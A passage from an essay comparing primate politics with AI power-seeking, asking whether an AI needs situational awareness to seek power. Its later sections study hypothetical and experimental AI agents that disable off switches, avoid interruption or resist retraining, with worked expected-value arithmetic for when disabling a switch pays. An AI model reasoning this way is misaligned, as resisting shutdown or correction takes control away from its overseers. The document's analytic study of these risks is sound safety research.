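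Apes do something similar when they search for food. In an experiment that Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published in 2001, chimpanzees and orangutans chose between tubes, one of which contained food. They were more likely to look inside the tubes before choosing if they had not seen where the food went. Here too, a simpler explanation is that an ape reaches for food if it remembers where the food is and otherwise looks around until it sees some. Many animals search for something they lack, and we don't usually assume that they are thinking about lacking it.

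Rhesus monkeys also pass a version of this test without lengthy training. *Monkeys Can Think about Thinking, Too*, in Scientific American, describes a study in which semi-wild monkeys faced two tubes hiding food, and most of them approached the gap in the centre, an efficient place to look from. To check whether the monkeys simply liked the centre, or went there whenever they felt unsure, the researchers also used a single tube with no opening in the middle. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?*, monkeys rarely approached the centre of this tube, where they could learn nothing, even when they had not seen which end the food went into.

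Laurie Santos, one of the researchers, sees the results as a hint that monkeys have feelings of certainty and uncertainty like ours. They may, but we can't tell from the experiments whether a monkey that looks for missing information also notices that it lacks it. We can't ask the monkey, as we could a person or even an AI model, though the model's answer may be unreliable.

If metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge or uncertainty and acting on it, Hampton's monkeys probably had it, because their choices depended sensibly on the state of their own memory. Reflective self-knowledge requires more, because the animal must also think of that state as its own. The learned-cue explanation is therefore a reason to doubt that the monkeys were reflecting, but it doesn't show that they were not. DeGrazia may be right to grant monkeys some introspective awareness on the basis of such experiments.

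### How much is missing, and in which animals?

Chimpanzees may have some reflective self-knowledge. Of the animals considered here, they have the most elaborate politics and show the best evidence of knowing something about themselves. Some recognise themselves in mirrors, and some seek information that they lack. Neither ability shows that Yeroen could think about why he wanted Nikkie as an ally, but we can't safely assume that he couldn't. Many chimpanzees, including wild ones, fail the mirror test, yet wild males still compete for rank. A chimpanzee can therefore probably be political without recognising its face, but this is little evidence about whether it can do so without reflecting.

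The evidence is clearer for monkeys. Untrained baboons and macaques consistently fail to recognise themselves in mirrors, and baboons in Namibia failed even though the marks interested them. We can be fairly confident that a baboon does not need to know its own face to know its own rank. The evidence that baboons lack introspection is much weaker. Rhesus macaques seem to have a simple form of metacognition. Researchers have closely studied what chacma baboons know about rank and family, but the metacognition experiments did not include them.

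These experiments also concern memories of pictures and the location of food. A monkey might know whether it remembers a picture and still be unable to think about its own wish for a higher rank. It is hard to see how to test for the second ability in an animal without language. But researchers might be able to test whether baboons notice gaps in their social knowledge. They could play a male a recording of the start of a contest between two rivals, but not the end. If he then watched the two more closely before approaching either, that would resemble what the apes did with the tubes. If he did not, even though a mistake could get him bitten, that would support Seyfarth and Cheney's view better than a mirror test can.

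The case that monkeys lack reflective self-knowledge still relies heavily on nobody having clearly found it. A safer claim is that nothing researchers have seen monkeys do in their politics requires reflection, which leaves open whether monkeys are capable of it.

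## How could an animal use its own position without reflecting on it?

When a baboon steps aside for one female and stands its ground against another, it must have kept something from earlier encounters. This may be as simple as a general readiness to back down or as detailed as a record of who beats whom. These would lead to different behaviour, and an animal could have any of them without thinking about itself.

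### What an animal might store

The simplest possibility is a single bodily state, a readiness to fight that changes with each win or loss, whoever the opponent was. This is enough to produce winner and loser effects. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, simulated groups of ten animals that knew only their own wins and losses and could not tell one opponent from another. In most of these groups, animals came to attack mainly those below them. But this mechanism cannot explain why a monkey that has just lost to one rival then threatens another of the same size.

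To respond differently to each opponent, the monkey needs a separate value for each one, which rises when that opponent gives way and falls when it does not. A monkey that recognises everybody in a stable group could get through most days this way. But the values change only when the monkey itself takes part in a contest, so they cannot explain why baboons look longer at a quarrel that reverses the ranks of two others, or how an animal could know what to expect from a stranger it has only watched.

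In a 2004 experiment, pinyon jays watched a stranger win against a bird they already knew to be dominant over them. When they first met the stranger, they behaved submissively, although it had never beaten them. They had apparently inferred their position relative to the stranger by combining a relationship they knew from experience with one they had only seen.

Male cichlids, small territorial fish from Africa, passed a similar test at Stanford University in 2007. A male watched fights among five others in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E, then chose which of two of them to approach. Lloyd reports in *Fish Capable of Human-like Logic* that bystanders typically chose the weaker fish, the safer companion, and that the tests included B and D, which had never fought each other. Each had one win and one loss, so a fish that only counted wins would have had no preference.

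*Fish can determine their social rank by observation alone, study finds* (2007), a news release, describes this as logical reasoning. The philosopher Colin Allen (2006) contrasts that explanation, in which the animal represents the whole order and works out from it how two unfamiliar opponents compare, with one in which it has learned associations that happen to produce the right choice. Either may be correct, but neither explains coalitions, because an animal can't work out whether C will help B just from knowing that A beats B.

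To know that, an animal needs a model of who is friends with whom and who yields to whom among the others, which it updates by watching them. Such a model would explain why chimpanzees moved away from the barks of a recent opponent's associate. But the animal would have to remember an entry for every pair, which is a lot, and some monkeys seem to miss things that the model would let them notice. Sinha (2017), in *Scio Ergo Sum*, reports that wild bonnet macaque females in southern India apparently responded to how long and how evenly the whole group groomed a female, but not to her bonds with particular partners. They may have remembered one summary for each animal instead of every pair.

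### A running score

Biologists use the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players to give each animal a single number. *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates* (Neumann, Kulik and colleagues, 2022) used Elo ratings to follow wild male crested macaques in Indonesia. The ratings are the researchers' tool, and nobody has shown that a macaque has anything like them in its head, but they illustrate how much an animal could do by storing one number for each individual.

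Before a contest between A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the formula gives A's chance of winning as:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Afterwards the winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where P is the chance the winner had beforehand, and the loser gives up the same number. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one. K sets how much a single contest matters. With K at 100 and four animals that all start at 1000, four contests go like this:

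| Contest | Winner's chance beforehand | Points transferred | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| A beats B | 50% | 50 | 1050 | 950 | 1000 | 1000 |
| B beats C | 43% | 57 | 1050 | 1007 | 943 | 1000 |
| C beats D | 42% | 58 | 1050 | 1007 | 1001 | 942 |
| D beats A | 35% | 65 | 985 | 1007 | 1001 | 1007 |

After three contests, the animals rank A, B, C, D by rating. B and D have never met, but B is 65 points ahead, so the formula gives B a 59% chance of beating D. It gives A a 65% chance against D.

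The same arithmetic can pass the cichlids' test. If we apply it to the four fights among the five fish, B ends up 7 points above D, and a second round of the same fights widens the gap to 26. A fish that kept a rough running score for each rival would therefore come to prefer D as a neighbour without reasoning about who must outrank whom. Passing the test shows that the fish learned by watching, but not that they used logic.

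A running score doesn't record who beat whom. In the table's fourth contest, D's upset win drops A to the bottom, and the formula then gives B a 53% chance against A, although A won their only contest. An animal that remembered that contest might predict the next one better, for instance if A had some advantage over B but not over D.

A score for each animal also leaves out loyalty. Neumann and colleagues recorded 128 coalitions and estimated each one's strength by adding the partners' rescaled ratings and subtracting the target's. Males who took part in coalitions went on to have higher ratings than expected, and their targets had lower ones. A macaque that kept similar scores could use them to judge whether two males together would be a match for a third, but not whether the two would fight on the same side.

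### With or without an entry for oneself

Suppose A is the animal that remembers. It could store all four ratings, including its own, or it could store only a mark for each of the other three. We might put B's mark into words as "yields to me", but A needs no word or symbol for "me". The mark only has to make A advance when it sees B, just as a different mark makes it retreat from D. In everyday encounters, A would behave the same way with either method.

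In "Thought without Representation" (1986), the philosopher John Perry explained how a fact can guide action without being represented. When people say that it is raining, they usually mean that it is raining where they are, without naming the place. Perry imagined the inhabitants of Z-land, who never travel and never hear about the weather elsewhere. They can dress sensibly for the rain without any idea of Z-land, because the weather they see and the weather they walk out into are always Z-land's. In Perry's terms, their beliefs about rain concern Z-land but are not about Z-land.

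Perry applied the same argument to the self. To pick up a cup of coffee, he has to use its distance and direction from himself, although he does not see himself among the objects in front of him. He doesn't need to represent whose arm should move, because the eyes that see the cup and the arm that reaches for it belong to the same person. Likewise, a monkey's memory of losing to D always comes from its own fights and always guides its own steps. Retreat makes sense because the monkey's rank is low, but the memory can guide the retreat without representing that rank.

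If the Z-landers began to receive weather reports from several places, they would need an idea of Z-land to know which report applied to them. By analogy, an animal needs to represent itself when it has to treat itself as one individual among others.

An animal could know a great deal about how others rank without including itself in the ranking, so third-party knowledge does not establish that it uses its own position. *Social cognition* (Zuberbühler and Byrne, 2006) describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys watched videos of conflicts between unfamiliar monkeys and learned to pick out the dominant one, then did the same with new videos. To do this, the monkeys needed more than labels for their own rivals, but the task did not involve their own rank.

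The jay findings don't establish that an animal reflects on its own position either. A jay could follow a simple rule: retreat from any bird that beats a bird it already retreats from. It would then extend its retreats from one rival to the next, and act as though it had worked out its own place in the hierarchy.

Sinha argues that bonnet macaques know their own rank. The evidence comes from 75 occasions when a female approached two lower-ranking females who were grooming and one of the two left. The lower-ranking groomer left on 63 of them. A groomer was more likely to leave if her rank was low, and also if the approaching female was close to her in rank. A statistical model that used the approaching female's rank, instead of the difference between her rank and the groomer's, did not explain who left. Sinha concludes that a female knows her own position and knows the ranks of others only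 relative to it.

This conclusion is shaky. The approaching female's rank can be calculated from the groomer's rank and the difference between their ranks. In a standard regression, a model using the groomer's rank and that difference therefore makes the same predictions as one using both females' ranks. If only one of the models worked, they must have differed in some other way. Low-ranking females might also leave more often because frequent defeats have made them timid, which requires no knowledge of rank.

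A sudden fall in rank may not be a better test, because males with either a list or marks could respond to it in the same way. If the second-ranking male loses to the fifth and has himself on a list, he has to move only his own entry to know that he should now yield to the third and fourth as well. A male with marks could reach the same result by the jays' rule, since he has seen the third and fourth beat the fifth.

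We could distinguish the two formats more clearly by testing whether an animal applies to itself something it has learned only about others. Researchers could put a red wristband on certain monkeys and arrange for others to give way to whoever wears it. They would then put the band on a monkey that had only watched. If that monkey treats itself as one of the group, it should move forward, expecting others to yield. If it keeps track only of the other animals, it should expect nothing new until it has tried moving forward.

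The monkey might only have learned to fear red, so the researchers should also test it when its opponent wears the band. A monkey that feared red would hang back whoever wore the band. A monkey that applied the rule to everyone, including itself, would advance when it wore the band and retreat when its opponent did. This test reverses the goggles test for chimpanzees, in which an animal must apply its own experience to another.

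A monkey could pass without reflecting on its position. It would need an entry for itself and some link between that entry and its own body, but it could have both without considering whether it was right about its rank or why it wanted a higher one.

### How far simple rules go

Friederike Range and Ronald Noë made an influential case in 2005 that simple rules could explain the coalitions of sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey. *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights* (Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez, 2012) summarises Range and Noë's argument that a monkey looking for help may simply turn to others that outrank it. This rule works well against an opponent ranked just above the monkey, because nearly all the monkey's other superiors also outrank that opponent.

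Coalitions form without recruitment in Charlotte Hemelrijk's simulations. In the version she ran with Ivan Puga-Gonzalez, 30 simulated monkeys stay near one another. When two get too close, one attacks if it expects to win. If it expects to lose, it may groom the other instead, especially when it is anxious. Winning makes an agent more likely to win again, and a fight makes those nearby more likely to act next. No agent asks for help, decides to give it or remembers who gave it. The researchers counted a coalition whenever two agents attacked the same target one after the other.

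The simulated females nevertheless behaved in many of the ways that observers have taken for political judgement. When aggression was intense, both partners outranked the target in 71% of coalitions, compared with 70% in real monkeys. When the animal that received help ranked below its opponent, the helper outranked both in 67% of cases, compared with 84% in real monkeys. Helpers also had a better relationship with the animal they helped than with its opponent in 70% of cases, compared with 67% in real monkeys.

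These patterns arose because high-ranking agents risked little by attacking, and agents that stayed close together had more chances to attack the same target. When Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez shuffled the ranks and made the agents interact with random partners, 94% of the significant patterns disappeared. When they instead adjusted statistically for rank and closeness, as field researchers do, the signs of reciprocity remained. In field studies, a correlation that survives such adjustments may therefore still be a by-product of where the animals are.

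The model does not fit all the data. When aggression was mild, the helper outranked both of the others in only 24% of the relevant cases, and 44% of coalitions consisted of two agents attacking one that outranked them both. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez treat the scarcity of high-ranking helpers as a testable prediction about more egalitarian species. More importantly, the agents never ask for help, so the model can't show how a real monkey chooses whom to ask. It therefore weakens the evidence from who supports whom much more than the evidence from recruitment, such as the finding that male bonnet macaques took account of how a possible ally ranked relative to their opponent.

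Hobson and colleagues looked for simple rules in records of aggression from 172 groups of 85 species. In 77% of the groups, the records fitted a "downward heuristic", in which animals attack any lower-ranked animal, however large the gap in rank. In 13%, animals concentrated their attacks on those just below them, and in 9% on those far below, which the researchers call bullying. One group of vervet monkeys fitted the bullying pattern. Closely related species were not especially likely to share a pattern, and groups of the same species sometimes differed.

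An animal can follow the downward heuristic by learning only whether each opponent ranks below it. The other two patterns require finer information, because the animal must distinguish slightly lower opponents from much lower ones. In simulations with realistic winner and loser effects, each of these two patterns appeared in about 2% of groups or fewer. But the simulated animals could not recognise their opponents, so this result does not rule out that real animals produce the patterns by learning a value for each opponent. For example, a monkey could target close competitors by attacking those it has only narrowly beaten before.

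The 77% also doesn't show that most animals know little, because a baboon could know the whole rank order and still attack everyone below it equally often. Animals also seem to change how they use their knowledge. *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society* (Hobson and DeDeo, 2015) found that monk parakeets in two newly formed groups began to aim their aggression at birds close to them in rank after about a week, presumably once they had learned who ranked where. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* reports that female gorillas choose targets based on their social environment and individual needs.

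### Where simple rules go wrong

To argue that animals have richer knowledge, one needs cases where they don't behave as a simple rule predicts. Chimpanzees in the Budongo Forest provide two. A rule of turning to any superior does not explain when victims exaggerated their screams, nor does closeness explain why other chimpanzees reacted differently to the same barks depending on which opponent they had fought.

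Sinha's macaques provide another example. When dominant females met one subordinate at a time, they were more likely to attack a higher-ranking one than a lower-ranking one. When they approached two grooming females and attacked one of them, they chose the lower-ranking one on 13 of 17 occasions, whereas the same habit would usually have led them to attack the higher-ranking one.

The sample is small, and if the dominant female were equally likely to attack either female, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. If the difference is real, a fixed habit towards each opponent can't explain it, because the same subordinate got different treatment depending on who was beside her. But the dominant female could have used graded marks to attack whichever of the two was further below her, without needing a list that included herself.

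Sooty mangabeys seem to do more than look for a superior. They tend to break up a grooming pair when the lower-ranking groomer is close to them in rank, or when the two groomers do not yet have a strong bond. A mangabey that does this is using its own position, but it also has to notice something about the relationship between the other two.

*Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* reaches a similar conclusion from the sequence of fights in a captive primate group. The animals mainly joined fights in response to what had happened between others, sometimes after more than an hour of peace, so they must have remembered earlier conflicts and who took part. Decisions about one opponent at a time could not explain the sequence, and neither could immediate competition for resources. A rule such as "join in when those two have been fighting" is quite simple, even though it involves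 three animals.

The evidence therefore counts against the simplest rules, but explaining it doesn't require animals to have a complete model of their group. Zuberbühler and Byrne suggest that sophisticated-looking tactics may rest on fairly simple mechanisms and a very good memory for individuals, kinship, rank and favours. This seems the most likely explanation for monkeys' tactics. Chimpanzees probably need a richer model, because they respond to changing friendships as well as ranks.

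### Rank in the brain

We might eventually learn from brain recordings which format monkeys use. *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation* describes a 2018 study by Jérôme Munuera and colleagues of how cells in the monkey brain respond to other monkeys' faces. Cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and reward, encoded the pictured monkey's rank the same way they encoded the reward value of other images. Two frontal regions, the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, did not encode rank in this way.

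A cell that responds to rank as a kind of value is equally consistent with marks on other animals and with a list. It fits with marks because it may signal how much another monkey matters to the viewer. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could record from the same cells while the viewer rises or falls in rank. If the cells encode distance from the viewer, their responses to a group-mate whose rank hasn't changed should shift.

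Brain imaging studies in people have compared hierarchies that include the viewer with hierarchies that don't. Participants in one study learned the ranks of a group of men and, for comparison, a group of planets. *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* concludes that the amygdala has a specialised role in social hierarchies, while the hippocampus, which is important for memory, represents hierarchies in general.

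The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that activity in both regions also followed social rank, whether or not the participant belonged to the hierarchy. But this activity was coupled with that of the medial prefrontal cortex only when people updated a hierarchy that included themselves. This additional coupling might reflect an entry for oneself in the brain's record of the hierarchy, or it might come from people thinking about how they were doing, which monkeys may not do.

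*The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reports that a monkey's rank is correlated with the volume of grey matter in its amygdala, hypothalamus and several other regions. The correlation doesn't show whether high rank changes the brain or certain brains help a monkey to rise. In either case, if such a difference makes a monkey bolder or more cautious, its rank can be linked to its behaviour without the monkey storing that rank as a fact about itself.

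## Does power-seeking in AI require situational awareness?

A monkey may be able to defend its rank without ever thinking about its rank. It is tempting to infer that a machine could gain power over people without knowing what it is or what situation it is in. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some monkeys and apes pursue power competently.
2. These animals lack reflective self-knowledge.
3. Competent pursuit of power therefore does not require reflective self-knowledge.
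4. An AI system could therefore seek power without situational awareness.

The first three steps survive with some repairs. The fourth does not follow from them, although it may be partly true for other reasons.

### Are the premises about primates true?

Primates regularly behave in ways that win them rank, allies and mates. If that counts as pursuing power, premise 1 is well supported. It is less well supported if pursuing power means planning to get it, and worries about AI are mostly about planning. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that seek power because it helps them achieve something else. A chimpanzee may simply like having high rank. If so, it is a better model for an AI system that came to value power for its own sake because gaining it went along with good results in training, a possibility that Carlsmith mentions but sets aside.

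Observers may also have exaggerated how clever these animals are. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn researchers who study scheming in AI models not to repeat the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace systematically recorded his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Observers' enthusiasm may have biased some accounts of ape politics too. If chimpanzees are worse at politics than they seem, premise 1 is doubtful. But if they are as successful as they seem and merely think less about it, the argument is stronger, because the same success requires less thought.

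Premise 2 is too strong, because chimpanzees may have some reflective self-knowledge and nobody has shown that monkeys have none. The argument still works if the animals' political behaviour does not depend on reflection.

The clearest support for this weaker premise comes from a computer simulation. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez's simulated monkeys formed coalitions in many of the patterns that field researchers see, although they never recruited allies and so match only part of what real monkeys do. We know the simulated monkeys didn't reflect because nobody programmed them to, whereas in baboons we have to infer a lack of reflection.

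### What an existence proof can settle

With premise 2 repaired, step 3 follows, but only as an existence proof. Evidence from primates can show that a certain kind of power-seeking is possible without reflection, but not that an unreflective AI system is likely to seek power, or how much it could get.

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what an AI system can do (its capability) from what it tends to do (its propensity). The primate argument is about capability. To show that AI systems are likely to seek power, researchers use mathematics instead of evidence from animals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the best policy for most goals keeps the agent's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

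Suppose an agent can reach any of three outcomes if it stays on, but only a fourth if someone shuts it down. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, shutdown is the best only one time in four.

Krakovna and Kramar applied similar reasoning to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed, among other things, that the agent learns a random goal from those that fit its training, then enters a new situation from which it cannot return to any familiar one.

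These results don't depend on what the agent knows about itself, because a policy here is only a rule that assigns an action to each state of the world. But a real system has to find a good policy, and it might need to know a good deal about itself to do that. Turner and colleagues also caution that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first two are that power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, and that such agents are likely to pursue it. The third and strongest is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other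 people and the rule of law.

Primates give some support to the claim that agents pursue power. But an alpha chimpanzee dominates only a single community, usually with the help of allies who can desert him. His success is no evidence for the strongest claim, that a system which understands as little about itself could outmanoeuvre a company or a government.

### Reflection is not the same as knowing one's situation

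The main weakness is in step 4, which replaces reflective self-knowledge with situational awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats situational awareness as a skill. A system has it to the extent that it can identify which of its knowledge applies to itself and its context, and use that knowledge to choose what to do. The paper says that researchers can test for this skill through behaviour, and distinguishes it from awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the word.

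Ngo and colleagues also say that a system with a lot of situational awareness would know how people will respond to its behaviour, especially what its supervisors are looking for and what would displease them. It would also know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, roughly how people trained it, and how they might deploy other copies of it.

A baboon has no equivalent of an AI's knowledge of its hardware and training, but a socially skilled primate knows about its superiors much as a situationally aware AI knows about its supervisors. Geladas mate quietly when the dominant male might hear. Chimpanzees under attack exaggerate their screams when a bystander is powerful enough to help, and subordinates competing for food keep track of which rival saw where the food went. These animals know a lot about their rank, their allies and who is watching, which is the closest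 thing primates have to an AI's situational awareness.

The primate evidence shows that an animal can gain power without reflective self-knowledge, but not that it can do so without tracking its situation. Showing that would take something like a chimpanzee that rose to the top without knowing who outranked whom or who would help whom. The successful males at Arnhem and Mahale did keep track of these things, and if anything, they suggest that doing so is a large part of political skill.

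*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes it easier to see how little of situational awareness is reflection. It divides situational awareness into five levels:

- recognising that one is an AI;
- telling one context from another, such as a test from real use;
- understanding one's own training;
- reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's future existence, modification or deployment;
- predicting one's own behaviour and modelling the limits of one's reasoning.

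Only the last level comes close to reflective self-knowledge. The paper describes the levels as progressive, but the animal evidence suggests that an agent can have some of them without the others. Geladas that keep quiet behind the dominant male's back are responding to context, and they can probably do this without any model of their own minds.

A narrower version of step 4 holds. A monkey can use information about its position that it cannot state, and an AI system might also act on information about its situation that it could not report. If so, it would lack *explicit* situational awareness but still have the part it needs to get its way. Asking such a system what it knows about itself would be a poor way to predict what it will do.

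### A robot that guards its off switch

A simple hypothetical robot supports step 4 better than any primate does. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public argument among AI researchers in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that the best way to fetch the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power. Yann LeCun replied mainly that nobody sensible would give a robot such a bare objective, and Tony Zador that attacking people would be risky because they might retaliate. Both objections concern whether real robots would be like Russell's, not whether his calculation is correct.

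In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch. It earns 100 points for delivering the coffee, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way, in which case it earns nothing. Disabling the switch removes this risk but takes time, so the robot loses 2 points.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 2 = 98. The best policy is therefore to disable it. In general, if p is the chance of a switch-off, V the value of the coffee and c the cost of disabling the switch, disabling pays whenever:

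p × V > c

Russell's claim that the robot would press its button however small the risk is right only if pressing carries no penalty. With a 2-point penalty, a 1% risk isn't worth removing, because the robot can expect 98 points if it presses the button and 99 if it doesn't.

To solve this problem, a program has to track whether the coffee has arrived, whether the switch works and whether the robot is on. The last of these, a variable with two values, is its entire representation of the robot, and nothing marks it as being about the program's own body. Suppose we rename it "the kitchen door is open" and replace the person at the switch with a draught that blows the door shut one time in ten. The arithmetic is the same, so the program will give up 2 points to wedge the door open, just as it would to protect itself. It needs no idea of itself, because there is only one robot for the variable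 to describe. The inhabitants of Perry's Z-land likewise need no idea of Z-land to dress for its weather.

However, someone had to put the switch into the problem and specify what it does. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues let small neural networks learn about a switch themselves. An agent moved around a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and lost a point at every step. One cell on the direct route had a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ended. The agent could disable this interruption by taking a longer route over a button.

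An agent trained with a method called A2C learned to use the button to avoid being interrupted. An agent trained with another method, Rainbow, neither sought nor avoided interruptions, provided that it learned from the move the interruption forced on it instead of the move it had tried to make. The agents did not differ in self-knowledge, so whether they resisted interruption must have depended on how they learned from experience.

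In another grid from the same experiments, the agents had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one cell after training, both kinds of agent behaved erratically, and some ran straight at the lava. So an agent that has learned to step on one button in one place will probably not recognise a different kind of off switch.

The A2C agent also had a million steps in which to practise, and it lost only the rest of an episode when it was interrupted. A system facing a permanent shutdown has no earlier one to learn from. It has to foresee what would happen, which requires a model of the world that includes the threat.

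### When the threat is a fact about the system itself

Foresight makes step 4 harder to defend, because many of the things that would give an AI system power or take it away are facts about that system, such as whether people can shut it down, copy it or retrain it. This is why Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness are in the first person. A system can answer them only if its model of the world includes something that represents the system itself.

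The coffee robot needs only one variable because there is only one robot and the problem already includes the right variable. Suppose an AI system reads a message saying that engineers will retrain Model C on Friday. If the system has no idea whether it is Model C, it has no more reason to resist than if the message were about another system.

Summerfield and colleagues say that situational awareness depends on the distinction between a third-party and a first-party understanding of the world. A system might know how engineers retrain models and still not recognize that this applies to itself. Similarly, a monkey that had watched others give way to whoever wore a red wristband, and then found the band on its own arm, would have to recognize that others would now give way to it.

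The system needs little self-knowledge to make the connection. It has to know that it is Model C, but it doesn't have to know anything about how Model C thinks. It might not even have to know which model it is, though it would still have to know that it was one of the five. It could then treat the message as a one-in-five risk of retraining, and by the coffee robot's arithmetic, a risk that size can easily be worth giving something up to remove.

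Ngo and colleagues argue, without assuming situational awareness, that a system with wide-ranging goals would find it useful to acquire resources and to persuade others or form coalitions with them. They bring in situational awareness when they discuss strategies that concern the system's own training. A system that understood its training could see that earning high reward would make people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and would make training less likely to change its goals. On this account, a system could seek power without situational awareness, but it would miss some of the most effective ways to do so.

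The question may matter less in practice than it seems to, because capable systems may acquire situational awareness whether or not power-seeking requires it. Ngo and colleagues point out that knowing about itself helps a system earn reward on many ordinary tasks. For example, a system that understands its own abilities can better judge which of two approaches is likely to work. Current models already show a good deal of situational awareness in tests.

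In 2021, Carlsmith cautioned against being too sure what any task requires, since people who argue that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor record. He noted, for instance, that the self-driving cars of the time had little of the broad understanding that driving might seem to require. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a power-seeking machine must know itself because ambitious people do.

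His warning has less force against the example of Model C. The reason to think the system needs self-locating knowledge there is that its plan depends on which model it is, and that would be true even if humans had never existed. The warning also makes the primate argument look less secure. Arguing that AI can manage without an ability because baboons do relies on the same kind of resemblance between minds, and an AI system may need an ability that baboons can do without.

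### What else power-seeking takes

Self-knowledge is at most one of several things that a system would need. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which we should worry that an AI will seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He groups them under three headings:

- **Agency.** The AI makes plans, its behaviour follows from them, and it is coherent enough to carry them through. It also considers plans that involve seizing power.
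- **Motivation.** It cares about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Its best plan for seizing power looks better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative.

Reflective self-knowledge isn't among these conditions. Carlsmith mentions situational awareness only under agency, together with strategic awareness, as the sort of understanding an AI would need to recognise a path to power and its benefits. A system that meets the agency condition may still not seek power, because it could be content with the alternative, care little for what power would bring, dislike what it would have to do, or fear the results of failing. Carlsmith admits that his earlier work left this part of the argument too vague.

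The coffee robot can illustrate several of these conditions if we change one feature of the problem at a time:

| Change to the problem | Expected points if it leaves the switch alone | Expected points if it tries to disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 | Disable |
| Ten trips, each with a 10% risk of a permanent switch-off | 586 | 998 | Disable |
| The robot still gets 90 points if someone switches it off | 99 | 98 | Leave alone |
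| The robot loses 50 points for tampering | 90 | 48 | Leave alone |
| One attempt in five fails, and the robot then gets no coffee | 90 | 78 | Leave alone |

With ten trips instead of one, the robot would give up as many as 414 points to disable the switch, up from 10. This is why Carlsmith gives so much weight to how far ahead a system looks. The last three changes all reverse the robot's choice without altering what it knows about itself. Once a system can see a way to gain or keep power, whether it tries depends on its goals and its chances of success. Self-knowledge matters earlier, because it helps determine which ways the system can see.

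Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful work from AI systems that lack the relevant kinds of strategic or situational awareness. Limiting awareness in this way seems to work against dangers that arise only if a system understands its training or knows which model it is. It would not help with the coffee robot, which guards its switch without knowing either of these things. Keeping that robot safe through ignorance would require leaving the switch itself out of its model of the world, and a robot that learned from experience might still discover it.

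## What have AI systems shown so far?

A machine counterpart of the baboon would be good at getting its way among rivals and have very little self-knowledge. Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, is probably the closest anyone has built.

### Alliances on a board

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate before every round of moves, often in private, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A player can rarely take defended territory without another player's support, but players are free to break their promises.

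Cicero had two main parts. A planning program estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average over 40 games in an anonymous online league. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, note that the language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also cite a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication skill.

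Cicero had to keep track of which power it was playing and who might attack it, so it had self-position. But its planning covered only the game, not Meta, its own training or the possibility that somebody would switch it off, so it lacked strategic awareness for the same reason as AlphaGo. In this way it resembles a political animal that doesn't reflect. Unlike the animal, however, it had researchers who gave it a planning method, the aim of winning and many human games to learn from. Cicero shows that a machine can manage alliances in a narrow setting with hardly any self-knowledge, but it provides little evidence about power over people outside a game.

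Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. The software described the board in words, marked the model's own territories with "You", and gave the model a private diary and a list of how it regarded the other powers. The software therefore told the model its own position, which an animal has to work out from experience.

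Larger models generally scored higher. The other players usually came to regard a model less favourably as its army grew, much as the middle male in Caplow's trios avoids the strongest. OpenAI's o3, one of the two best players, unusually stayed on good terms with its neighbours while it grew. This may have held it back. When the researchers turned negotiation off, o3 beat the other top model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points, a gap chance would produce about 2% of the time. With negotiation on, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends, but they did not test this directly.

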